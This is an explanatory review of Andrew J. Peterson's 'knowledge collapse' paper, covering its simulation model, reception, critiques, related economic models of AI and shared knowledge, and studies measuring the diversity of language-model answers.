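# The Reception of Andrew J. Peterson's Paper on AI and Knowledge Collapse

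## What the 2024 paper argued and how it was published

Knowledge collapse is a hypothetical process in which a society's reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) gradually narrows what its members know and what they think is worth finding out. Andrew J. Peterson, a researcher at the University of Poitiers in France, gave the term this meaning in a paper posted online in April 2024 and published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025. The paper is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other researchers have since built mathematical models of the idea, measured the variety of AI output, and run experiments on the feedback loops that might cause knowledge collapse.

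LLMs learn from an enormous range of text, yet they tend to answer with whatever is most common in it. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) accepted that this is usually what a user wants, but worried that rare, specialised or unconventional knowledge would fall out of use once most people got most of their information this way. His example is a user who asks "What causes inflation?" and gets the answer "monetary policy". The answer is not false, but economists disagree about inflation, and a good reply would at least outline the main schools of thought. Peterson suggested that this failure may matter more than hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to present invented facts as real, because a reader can often check a concrete fact, while many questions have no single answer to check against.

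Peterson informally defined knowledge collapse as a narrowing over time of the information available to people, and of their sense of which information is available and useful. The narrowing of their sense matters because an archive is of no use if nobody thinks it worth visiting. He cited earlier losses of knowledge, including the Roman recipe for concrete and the ability of hunter-gatherers to identify thousands of plants, when most people today know a few dozen.

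In an appendix, Peterson distinguished what people could in principle retrieve from what actually comes to mind. All the world's biologists, working together with every record available, could compile a much longer list of animals than a one-day survey asking everyone on earth to name animals would produce. He called the shorter list "human working knowledge" and argued that it often matters more in practice, since a doctor or an inventor starts from what comes to mind. He used "epistemic horizon" for the knowledge a community considers both practical to obtain and worth having. The appendix defines knowledge collapse as the shrinking of working knowledge and of this horizon relative to everything human communities once knew.

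### Model collapse and the human version of the problem

Peterson took the word "collapse" from research on AI training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for what happens when developers train each new model on text from the previous one. Rare content disappears first, and later models produce a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to the original data. Peterson worked from a 2023 preprint by the same group.

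Sampling alone is enough to start the process. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions some obscure fact. A sample of 5,000 texts will probably miss it, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on its predecessors' output. Performance fell over the generations, though only slightly when they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round. Later work estimates a smaller danger to AI developers. *Position* (2025), a review of the competing definitions of model collapse, argues that catastrophic failure is unlikely where synthetic data accumulate alongside real data. It still predicts some loss of rare content, though the size and speed of that loss are uncertain.

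Peterson asked instead what happens to the people who use AI. Unlike an AI model, which cannot choose its training data, a person can choose to read a book rather than a summary of it. If everyone neglects the tails of the distribution, the knowledge there should become more valuable, which gives anyone who notices a reason to seek it out. Peterson devotes most of the paper to when this incentive is strong enough to correct the neglect.

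Peterson saw two forces working against it. One is the "streetlight effect", named after the person who looks for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. The other is the information cascade, a standard idea in economics, in which people who see what others chose, but not what they privately knew, may copy the choice and ignore their own information. Someone who never encounters a minority view may infer that earlier people looked into it and found nothing.

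### How the simulation works

Peterson represented knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the tall middle and tail knowledge in the thin outer parts. In his simulation, the truth was a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal curve with slightly fatter tails. He called the curve a metaphor and did not claim that real knowledge has this shape.

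In each round, 25 people choose among three options. They can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, which represents archival research or reading an entire book. They can pay less for an AI sample, which comes from the same curve with both ends cut off, or they can buy nothing. The discount rate sets the price of the AI sample as a fraction of the full price, so a rate of 0.8 makes the AI sample 20% cheaper. The truncation limit sets how far from the mean the AI samples reach. Each person's expected gain from learning is also scaled by a multiplier, drawn from a lognormal distribution, that can represent ability or enthusiasm.

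Each purchase adds a sample to a shared pool. The simulation places a small smooth bump at each of the 100 most recent samples and adds the bumps together, a technique called kernel density estimation. The resulting curve, the public distribution, represents what the community collectively believes. If all 25 people buy in every round, the 100 samples cover only four rounds, so old discoveries drop out quickly unless somebody makes them again.

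To compare the public distribution with the truth Peterson used the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap at all:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

A buyer's payoff is how much the new sample reduces the distance between the public distribution and the truth, times the buyer's personal multiplier. If the public distribution was 0.5 from the truth before the purchase and 0.4 after it, the sample contributed 0.1. Peterson compared this to a patent, which rewards an inventor for adding something new to public knowledge.

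Nobody knows in advance what a sample will be worth. People rely on a running estimate for each type of sample and revise it after every round in light of the payoffs they observed. The learning rate, η, controls how far they revise. The paper prints the rule as

new estimate = old estimate + η · (old estimate − observed payoff)

which has the sign the wrong way round. If people expected 0.10 and observed 0.20, the printed rule would lower their estimate. The bracket should read "observed payoff − old estimate". This is probably a slip in the text and not in the program, because Peterson reports that faster learning reduces the damage, and the printed rule would push people further from the evidence the faster they learned.

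People in the model are rewarded only for samples that bring public belief closer to the truth, but every sample counts equally in the public distribution. Peterson reasoned that the public has limited attention and cannot assess each claim it hears. A person who buys a cheap AI sample therefore saves money but adds a little weight to the middle of the distribution, to everyone else's detriment.

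The last ingredient is generational turnover, in which newcomers arrive at regular intervals and take the current public distribution for the whole of what can be known. After that, even the expensive sample comes from a curve with the public distribution's spread, and the truncation limit narrows to match. In a simplified extreme case, if the truth were a normal curve and everybody bought AI samples cut off at 0.75 standard deviations, the spread would fall to about 42% of its original size, ignoring smoothing. The narrowing would compound because the next generation would make its cut within that smaller spread.

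Peterson wrote that these generations could be human generations or steps in a chain of AI systems. As an example of the first, he suggested that later astronomers might have reconsidered the idea of a sun-centred universe sooner if earlier generations had not neglected the works of Aristarchus of Samos, who held it in the 3rd century BCE. An example of the second is a person reading an AI summary of an AI-written article that draws on Wikipedia pages edited with AI. With a chain of AI systems, the whole process could take very little time.

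### The default run and its arithmetic

In the default run the truncation limit is 0.75 standard deviations, a new generation arrives every 10 rounds, and the learning rate is 0.05. That truncation is severe. About 42% of a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom lies beyond 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, so the AI of the default run leaves out a good deal more than obscure knowledge. Peterson reported these distances after nine generations:

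| Price of an AI sample | Discount rate | Hellinger distance from the truth | Ratio to the no-discount case | Multiple printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 | – |
| 20% cheaper | 0.8 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.5 | 0.40 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

The 2.3 figure became the paper's headline result, and rounding can explain why it differs from 2.4. A distance that rounds to 0.09 could be as high as 0.095, and 0.22 divided by 0.095 is about 2.3. Rounding cannot explain the second figure, because even the most favourable values keep the ratio for a 50% discount above 4.1. A misprint for 4.2 would fit the numbers, but that is a guess.

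The discrepancy was already in the first version, where Peterson also printed "2.3 or 3.2 times". The abstract of the journal version, *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025), repeats the 2.3 and does not mention the 50% case. The notes to the public code, which Peterson (2025) released as *knowledge-collapse*, match the simulation scripts to the paper's figures but list no distances and do not explain the discrepancy. If the printed distances are right, the paper understates its result for the larger discount.

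In the simulation, "further from the truth" means that the public distribution is too narrow, and the distance measures by how much. Nobody comes to believe anything false in the ordinary sense, because every AI sample is a genuine sample from the middle of the true curve. In the comparison case, AI is available at full price, and people still buy an AI sample just often enough to learn that it is worth less. The multiple of 2.3 is therefore the effect of making AI cheaper. The paper gives no figure for a world without AI.

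### What worsens or slows the narrowing

Peterson varied the learning rate from 0.001, at which people hardly learn from past payoffs, to 0.1. Slow learning left public knowledge much narrower, though it did little harm when the discount was modest. Fast learning limited the harm even from a deep discount. This natural correction depends on people being able to see that tail knowledge is valuable.

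The truncation limit had a large effect too. Cheap AI did almost no damage when it covered the true distribution out to two standard deviations from the mean, omitting only about 5% of it. The damage was large when the limit was 0.25 standard deviations, which omitted about four fifths. The width of the tails mattered less. Peterson compared 3 degrees of freedom (fat tails) with 10 and with 9,999 (nearly normal), and fatter tails noticeably increased the damage only when AI was more than about 30% cheaper.

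In Peterson's simulation, the word "collapse" fits only when there is generational turnover. Without turnover, public knowledge lost some of its tails, but Peterson described the resulting distribution as stable and not collapsing. With turnover, the distance between public knowledge and the true distribution jumped, and it made no significant difference whether generations changed every 3, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. Cheap AI is enough to thin the tails in this simulation, but knowledge narrows progressively only if newcomers also mistake the remaining knowledge for all of it.

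### Remedies

Peterson's three proposals correspond to these settings. He wanted people to remember that niche and eccentric knowledge may be valuable and to keep seeking it out, which corresponds to faster learning in the simulation. He did not think his results justified a ban on AI, but he wanted safeguards against complete reliance on it. For every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, he wrote, somebody should read the book itself and report what the summary distorts. He also mentioned public subsidies for tail knowledge, which governments already provide when they fund scholarship and the arts, and the need to monitor AI's effect on the income of journalists who produce original reporting. He made these suggestions by analogy with the model. He left subsidies as a possible extension, and none of his runs includes a person who checks summaries against the original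 book.

The second proposal is to avoid chains of AI systems that rely on one another's output, the machine counterpart of generational turnover. At a minimum, this requires a way to tell human text from AI text. Peterson also saw promise in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model draws on retrieved documents when it answers, because it could keep original sources accessible.

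His third proposal, which corresponds to a wider truncation limit, is that AI output should represent the full range of what people know. He noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, could work against this, because people may well prefer a single, simple answer to a survey of positions. He also wanted students to ask how representative an AI answer is, as well as whether it is true.

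### Publication history

Peterson created the code repository on 1 April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *knowledge-collapse* (2024), an index entry for the research software. On 4 April, he posted the first version of the paper on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before or alongside formal review. This version contained the theory and the simulation but no data about real AI systems. The second version, posted on 22 April, kept the simulation and its numbers and added an empirical section. For that section, Peterson asked four language models what philosophers say about human well-being and measured how varied the models' answers were.

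*AI & Society* published the article online on 19 January 2025 and then in volume 40, issue 5 (June 2025), pages 3249–3269. The journal abstract closely follows the second version's abstract, including the sentence about measuring the diversity of AI output. Peterson last changed the repository on 18 February 2025, and it now holds code for both the simulation and the empirical section.

### First reactions

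The paper reached a general audience within days. In *AI and the Problem of "Knowledge Collapse"*, an article on the technology site HackerNoon dated 9 April, Young (2024) reported that the paper had gone viral that week on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. Young used stronger terms than Peterson, describing a "civilization-level threat" where Peterson had written of lost innovation, unfairness and a poorer cultural heritage. He also wrote that only very strong incentives could offset the collapse. This is more pessimistic than the simulation, in which a modest discount did limited harm even when people learned slowly.

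Young found the argument coherent but light on counterarguments, and he wanted real-world evidence beyond a simulation, such as measures of the diversity of knowledge over time. Peterson's second version, which appeared 13 days later, partly met this request with a new section that measured the diversity of AI answers at one moment, but not the diversity of what people know. Young also asked whether wider access to knowledge might be a net gain for innovation even if it pulls people towards the conventional. The simulation cannot be used to settle this, because it measures social welfare by the distance between public belief and the truth and leaves out the money and effort that people save by using AI.

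*To avoid AI-driven "knowledge collapse", humans must actively preserve specialized expertise*, a report on the AI news site The Decoder, stayed closer to the paper. It led with the inflation example and covered Peterson's view that representativeness may be a bigger problem than hallucination. Like Young, however, it mistakenly presented the headline number, 2.3, as a comparison with a world that has no AI. Peterson's baseline was a world in which AI is available and costs as much as doing the work in full.

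## Criticisms of the assumptions and later formal models

The headline figure of 2.3 depends on several choices in the simulation, some of which Peterson acknowledged. Other weaknesses are inferred from the model's set-up, not drawn from published critiques. Most published criticism concerns a later economic model that also uses the term "knowledge collapse".

### What the 2024 result depends on

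The truncation limit matters most. At the default setting, the AI can supply only about the central 58% of the true distribution. When Peterson widened the limit to two standard deviations, the harm almost disappeared. He did not use his later measurements of real language models to set the limit. He replies, in effect, that he varied the limit and that developers should aim for the wide setting.

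The AI in the simulation also never returns anything from beyond the truncation limit, however often people ask. Real language models occasionally produce rare information, and a more specific question can bring it out. Peterson noted that people who knew their samples were truncated could in principle reconstruct the missing part statistically, but he set this aside because nobody has a comparable method for recovering source knowledge from AI text.

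AI can now also find new mathematics. In October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described how specialists were studying OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in computer science. This rules out any general claim that AI is confined to the middle of existing knowledge. It is weaker evidence against Peterson's assumption, which concerns the answers people get to ordinary questions. A system that can prove a new theorem may still answer "monetary policy" when somebody asks what causes inflation.

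Without generational turnover, Peterson found only a stable loss of tails, and the turnover assumption is stronger than it first appears. Turnover narrows even the full-price samples, so a person willing to spend a year in the archive can no longer find what the previous generation neglected. The rising value of neglected knowledge is supposed to draw people back to it, but after a turnover little of it is left to find.

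In reality, a neglected book often remains available, but Peterson argues that neglect can become real loss. He noted that Christian communities preserved canonical texts and neglected or banned others, and that we know authors such as Basilides only through the writings of people who denounced them. This argument is stronger for manuscripts than for digital text, and Peterson's appendix acknowledges that digitised archives can bring obscure sources to more readers.

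Another problem with the one-dimensional curve is that it gives everyone the same centre, although knowledge that is obscure to the public may be routine for a specialist. When an AI gives a layperson the standard engineering answer, it is supplying tail knowledge from that person's point of view. The curve also has no place for error. Every sample is treated as genuine, so thinner tails are always a loss, but many unconventional beliefs are in fact mistaken. Peterson offered the curve only as a metaphor and wrote that he uses "knowledge" for beliefs whether or not they are true, a usage that suits cultural heritage better than medicine.

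Peterson counted every sample equally on the grounds that the public has limited attention. But everyone in the simulation can see past payoffs, so the community gives AI samples the same weight as full samples despite having evidence that full samples are worth more. Textbooks, peer review and encyclopaedias exist partly to give some claims more weight than others. If samples with higher payoffs counted for more, cheap AI would presumably do less to concentrate the public distribution around its centre, but Peterson did not test this. He did vary the number of recent samples that make up public belief, and reported only a trivial effect.

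Finally, the appendix sets a stricter standard for collapse than the results meet. Peterson defined it there as variance shrinking to zero, so that all knowledge ends up at a single point:

lim (t → ∞) σ²(p_true(x)_t) = 0

The formula refers to the true distribution, which stays fixed in the simulation while the public distribution narrows. If the public distribution collapsed to a single point, its Hellinger distance from the truth would be 1, but the two discounted runs end at 0.22 and 0.40. If the true and public distributions were both normal, public belief would keep about 64% and 41% of the true spread, respectively, which is a lot of narrowing but still far from a single point.

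One of Peterson's results suggests that the narrowing slows down. Over 100 rounds, the final distances from the truth hardly differed whether a new generation arrived every 3 rounds (about 33 turnovers) or every 20 (at most five). If each turnover removed a similar share of the remaining spread, 33 turnovers should have narrowed it far more than five. Peterson's main text defines knowledge collapse more loosely, as a large and increasing distance from the truth. This definition fits the results better, though he reported distances only at the end of each run.

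### A different model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) gave a related warning in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* without relying on several of these assumptions. All three work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Daron Acemoglu is a Nobel laureate in economics. The paper is about agentic AI, which they describe as AI that gives advice tailored to a person's situation.

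Good decisions in their model require both general and specific knowledge. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center, which published the working paper, gives the example of an investor. She needs to know the difference between shares and bonds, which is general knowledge, and how much risk she can tolerate, which is specific. People usually acquire both kinds through the same effort, and in doing so add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.

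In the model, people add to shared knowledge as a by-product of working for their own benefit. For example, a programmer tracks down a rare bug to repair her own system, and other programmers benefit if she writes up the solution. The model assumes that each person's contribution to shared knowledge is too small to influence her own choices, so she decides how hard to work based only on the private benefit. When AI supplies that benefit directly, she works less and contributes less to shared knowledge.

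Acemoglu and colleagues measured general knowledge by its precision, X, which is the inverse of the community's remaining uncertainty. From one period to the next it follows

1/X_next = 1/(X + λ·I·e) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the size of the group that pools its knowledge, λ is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes each period. If effort stops, uncertainty grows by Σ² every period and X approaches zero.

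A fall in general knowledge also makes effort less rewarding, because in the model specific knowledge is worth nothing on its own. A doctor who observes a patient's symptoms, for example, may be unable to help without understanding the disease. People therefore make less effort, which reduces general knowledge further.

Whether this spiral ends at zero depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% drop in the reward cuts effort by about a third. When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 6, halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter of its previous level but the effort people choose to an eighth, so X keeps falling.

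Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate AI lowers general knowledge but does not create a trap. Above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, while one that starts with enough can keep it if the AI is only moderately accurate. Above a certain level of accuracy, the community loses all its general knowledge regardless of how much it started with.

More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off even though each of them uses it sensibly. Better advice always helps with today's decision, but by less as the advice approaches perfection. Meanwhile, the fall in effort reduces the general knowledge that later decisions depend on, and each further loss does more harm when little is left. Under a technical condition on what people know at the start, welfare rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls. In collapse-prone communities that pool knowledge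 very widely, the accuracy that maximizes welfare is more than 80% of the level that triggers complete collapse, which would leave a regulator little room for error.

Acemoglu and colleagues considered a regulator who adds noise to AI advice to keep its accuracy at the best level. The Stone Center says a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy, is generally necessary. But in the paper itself, the moratorium is unnecessary if general knowledge is still high enough.

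Wider pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare in this model, but it may matter who does the pooling. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that combine people's beliefs. They found that systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improved learning, and that replacing them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect. That result is closer to Peterson's worry about niche knowledge.

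### How the two models compare

| | Peterson | Acemoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What AI supplies | Cheap samples from the middle of what is known | Accurate advice for one person's situation |
| How shared knowledge suffers | People contribute narrower samples | People learn less, so they contribute less |
| How the public combines evidence | It counts every sample equally | It weighs evidence by its precision |
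| Does the truth change? | No | Yes, so old knowledge loses value |
| What collapses | The range of public knowledge | The precision of general knowledge |
| Effect of better AI | Wider coverage reduces the harm | Higher accuracy can increase the harm |

Peterson's paper and the economic model use "knowledge collapse" in nearly opposite mathematical senses. In Peterson's definition, variance goes to zero and the community is left with one narrow view. In the economic model, precision goes to zero, so the community's uncertainty grows without limit. Evidence that AI answers resemble one another is therefore relevant to Peterson's definition, while evidence that people have stopped sharing what they learn is relevant mainly to the economic model.

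The economic model therefore does not confirm Peterson's result, but it shows that easily obtained private answers could damage shared knowledge even if the public weighed all its evidence correctly. This addresses one objection to the general worry.

Acemoglu and colleagues described their paper as, to the best of their knowledge, the first theoretical analysis of collective learning in the presence of AI agents. Their related-work section does not mention Peterson, and the reference list in the version dated 20 February 2026 does not include his paper. The claim is defensible if "theoretical analysis" is read narrowly, because Peterson ran simulations and proved no theorems. But almost two years earlier, he had used the same term, "knowledge collapse", for AI's effect on what a community knows.

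### Objections to the economic model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, credited Peterson with naming the problem earlier. They accepted that people who rely on AI may contribute too little to shared knowledge, but raised five objections to the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Some of these also apply to Peterson.

Critics objected that the model fixes the split between general and specific knowledge, so it cannot count new skills that people develop by working with AI. They also disputed the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge, since AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are available to every biologist. AI could also help people share more of what they know, for example by making it easier for a clinician to publish a report on a difficult case. Both objections also apply to Peterson's model, in which the true distribution never grows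 and the AI draws samples only from the middle of it.

Acemoglu and colleagues had partly anticipated the second objection. In one extension of their model, AI generates some general knowledge, which keeps the total above zero. In another, more accurate AI also improves pooling, and the main conclusions still hold if the improvement is not too fast. However, the AI's contribution in the first extension is fixed. If it grew with accuracy, as Kallel and El Louadi suggested, general knowledge could rise as AI improved.

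Kallel and El Louadi objected that the model's results depend entirely on the elasticity of effort, which was not measured for the model. They expected it to vary between occupations, since licensing, liability and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning. Peterson's simulation has no such elasticity, but its truncation limit, discount and learning rate have equally large effects and are just as uncertain.

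Kallel and El Louadi proposed comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times. However, they define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, while the threshold of 4 concerns the response of effort to its reward. An estimate of their measure would not directly show whether the response to reward is above 4.

The historical objection applies equally to both models. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and Kallel and El Louadi saw the long series of similar alarms as a reason to be cautious about new ones. Peterson had cited the same dialogue, along with Yeh Meng-te, who argued in the 12th century that the rise of books had contributed to a decline in scholarship. Kallel and El Louadi conceded that AI may be different because it can replace a step of reasoning, while earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted the results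 of reasoning.

Finally, they object that a cap on accuracy is politically unrealistic, because no company wants to make its product worse and an international agreement would be hard to enforce. This objection does not apply to Peterson, who asked for AI that covers more of what people know.

Kallel and El Louadi also tested the argument against their own simplified version, which predicts that AI advice gets worse as general knowledge declines. They call this the theory's most distinctive prediction, but it is not in the original. In the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, AI accuracy is fixed, and general knowledge can vanish while the personal advice stays good. Steady AI quality would therefore count against only the simplified version.

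In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objected that the economic model consists of identical cohorts with no overlap between generations. She argued that adding an older generation would change the model's central results about stability. The same objection can be made to the turnover in Peterson's model, since his newcomers judge the limits of knowledge from current public belief and have no elders who remember more.

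### Rogers' paradox and people who check

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) approached the problem through Rogers' paradox, which Alan Rogers described in 1988. The paradox is that low-effort copying can spread through a population without raising its average success.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it subtracts 0.3, so people who learn for themselves get 0.7. Copying takes no effort, but a copied answer may be out of date. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have just learned, and they get more than 0.7 on average. As copying spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, and more of the copied answers are wrong. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 70% of the time. By then it is common, and the average benefit is still 0.7, the same as if everyone learned for themselves.

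In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated a population that could also learn from an AI system that tracked the population's average. According to Le, the paradox persisted until people could override the AI and relearn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

Le added the effect of people's choices on later AI models. Some people find things out for themselves and others ask the AI, and what both groups write becomes training data for the next model. When everyone faces the same cost of learning, the AI's accuracy settles at 1 minus that cost, and people end up no better off than they would be without the AI. If the cost is 0.3 and 5% of facts change between releases, keeping accuracy at 70% requires about 12% of the training text to come from the first group.

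In Le's model, people can escape the paradox by checking answers. If checking costs 0.05 and people relearn only when an answer is wrong, the average payoff settles at about 0.93. Checking raises the payoff above its level under the paradox as long as it costs less than c(1 − c), where c is the cost of learning. That limit is 0.21 in this example. Le has not tested this with real users.

The strict paradox also holds only if everyone faces the same cost of learning. When Le let this cost vary between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff was 0.84 with AI and 0.70 without it, and the gains went to people with high learning costs. This gives some support to Young's 2024 suggestion that wider access to knowledge could be a net benefit.

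In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) modelled people who choose between doing a task themselves and using an AI that becomes less useful as more people rely on it. In their model, average welfare could fall below its level before AI, depending on how severe model collapse was and how strong an incentive people had to do the task without AI.

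Le also criticised earlier work, including Peterson's, for not separating two ways copying loses knowledge. A copy can be incomplete, or it can accurately repeat something that is no longer true. To separate them, Le trained successive versions of OPT-125m on statements about where 2,000 invented people lived, with 30% of the text fresh and the rest written by the previous version.

When nobody moved to a new city, versions that each restarted from the original pretrained model gave no outdated answers but knew only 19% of the facts, compared with 55% for models trained only on fresh text. When 40% of the people moved between versions, the restarted models named an old city for 8% of people, compared with 21% for models that continued from their predecessor's weights. Peterson's simulation is about incomplete copies, because its truth never changes, while the economic model is about knowledge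 that goes out of date.

Le showed that somebody must keep spending resources on learning even in an unchanging world, as long as copying is imperfect. This supports Peterson's proposal that somebody should still read the whole book. But the people who check answers in Le's model only find out whether they are true. A user who is told that monetary policy causes inflation can confirm this in an economics textbook and may stop there, without looking for other causes. To protect tail knowledge, people would have to check what an answer leaves out, which is harder and probably takes more resources.

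## Measurements of diversity in AI answers and in public knowledge

The harm in Peterson's simulation depends heavily on the truncation limit, which he chose rather than measured. Several research groups have since measured how varied AI answers are. There is much less evidence on whether people's own knowledge has narrowed.

### Peterson's own test

In a test added to the second version of his paper, Peterson asked GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B about human well-being. He chose the subject because every culture has some view of it and there is no general consensus.

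He wrote five prompts. The first asked what philosophers say, the second asked about "diverse" philosophers, and the third asked for as many diverse philosophers and traditions as possible. The fourth asked for twenty names, and the fifth for up to twenty names from one of 34 regions, such as China or the Islamic world. He then matched the answers to a reference list of 2,693 philosophers and traditions, which he had compiled from the models' own output and an online encyclopedia of philosophy.

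Peterson scored the answers with Pielou's evenness index, which divides the Shannon entropy of the mentions by its largest possible value. The index is 1 if every entry on the list is equally common and 0 if one entry gets all the mentions. Its mean was 0.55 for the plain question and 0.86 when he asked by region. All three models in his table, which omits Llama 2, scored lower when he added the word "diverse" to the plain question, with GPT-3.5 falling from 0.55 to 0.37.

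Part of the gain from asking by region comes from the test's design. The fifth prompt consisted of 34 different questions, so the combined answers would have become more varied even if each had stayed conventional. Still, the models could evidently supply less familiar names to a user who knew which region to ask about. Across all five prompts, Aristotle received 4,779 mentions and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum 1,080, while the medieval Persian philosopher Avicenna received 83.

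Peterson also offered four definitions of a representative answer. The strictest gives every valid item the same chance of appearing, which he thought unreasonable for many purposes. Another ties the chance to the user's task, since a doctor who asks for possible diagnoses wants the common diseases first. He also considered making it proportional to the size of a social group or to some other relevant weight. The weakest definition, minimal representativeness, requires only that every valid item have some chance of appearing:

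P(x) > 0 for every valid item x

Pielou's index measures how close the answers come to the strictest definition, so a low score is not necessarily a fault. Minimal representativeness is easier to defend but hard to test, because a philosopher missing from 1,000 answers might appear in the next 1,000.

### Counting distinct claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test, which looked at claims about the world. They tested 27 AI systems on 155 topics and collected 1.7 million responses containing 70 million claims. The topics included general subjects, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, as well as people and events from 12 countries. They called the variety of claims in a set of AI answers its "epistemic diversity".

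For every topic, they gave each system the same 200 prompts, such as a request to write an essay about the topic. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then split each answer into separate claims, three sentences at a time. A second model compared the claims, and two claims went into the same cluster if each implied the other. Similar wording was not enough, because even "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its direct denial score 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity.

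To score the clusters, Wright and colleagues used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into cluster i. Suppose an AI names four causes of inflation. If it names each equally often, D is 4. If monetary policy makes up 70% of the claims and the other three causes 10% each, D is exp(0.94), or about 2.6. The answers still contain four causes, but they are only as varied as 2.6 equally common ones. A system with twice the D of another is effectively twice as diverse, which is not true of raw entropy.

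A larger sample usually turns up more rare claims, so a fair comparison needs samples that are equally complete. Ecologists estimate completeness, or coverage, from the number of species they have seen only once. If 100 out of 1,000 claims occur only once, about 10% of further claims would probably be new, so coverage is about 90%. Wright and colleagues trimmed the AI samples on each topic to the lowest coverage that any system reached.

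### Newer models are more varied, but less so than a web search

Wright and colleagues found that epistemic diversity rose over about three years of model releases in every model family they tested except Qwen. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored more than five times as high as the version of GPT-4o released a year earlier. Every system still scored lower than a set of up to 40 Google results per topic, which the researchers collected on 1 January 2026 for the current version of their paper.

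| Source of the claims | Average Hill-Shannon diversity |
|---|---|
| Typical model without retrieved documents | about 940 |
| Typical model with RAG | about 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the most varied system | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

Search therefore scored 18.7% higher than GPT-5, and more than three times as high as a typical model answering without retrieved documents. The true gap is probably larger, because the web pages gave a less complete sample than the AI answers did.

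RAG raised a typical model's score by about 70%. Compared with medium-sized models, those with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored about 190 points lower, while those with up to 8 billion scored about 220 points higher. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so give a narrower range of answers. The size comparison includes only models of known size, which excludes OpenAI's.

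RAG increased diversity more for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics from other countries. The increase was larger where the search results were themselves more varied (a correlation of 0.73). The searches were run from the US region, which may have left out material from elsewhere.

Wright and colleagues also compared AI claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles significantly more for any. The questions were in English, so the result applies to English-speaking users and doesn't show how much a user would gain by asking in the local language.

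Several of these methods also appear in Peterson's test. Raising e to the power of his Shannon index gives Hill-Shannon diversity. By this measure, GPT-3.5's answers to his plain question were as varied as about 77 equally common names, and its answers by region were as varied as about 790. Wright and colleagues broke up oversized clusters with DBSCAN, the algorithm Peterson had used to merge different names for the same philosopher. They also described their Wikipedia comparison as equivalent to his minimal representativeness. The two match only loosely, because his condition is only that an item can appear, while their score also depends on how often it appears.

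### Does the trend count against Peterson?

Wright and colleagues presented the rise in diversity as a "positive counter" to work on knowledge collapse, citing Peterson. The rise is reassuring about one part of his argument, because more varied answers correspond roughly to a wider, and so less harmful, truncation limit.

Peterson did not predict that each new model would be narrower than the last. His result also depends on people choosing cheap AI over fuller sources and on generational turnover, and Wright and colleagues tested neither. They measured what AI systems offer, not whether the people who use them have stopped reading anything else, and more people might stop if the answers improve.

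The study covered only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, so it excluded the most obscure subjects, where a loss of tail knowledge would matter most. It included no Claude or Gemini models and no model newer than GPT-5.

The comparison with search sets 200 AI answers against as many as 40 web pages, and hardly anyone would read all of either. It therefore measures what a population could find, and one person who reads a single good AI answer might still see more viewpoints than one who opens a single web page. False claims also add as much to the score as true ones. The clustering missed about 14% of the stray claims that belonged in an existing cluster, which makes answers look more varied than they are. This error may favour web pages, because their many authors word the same claim in different ways.

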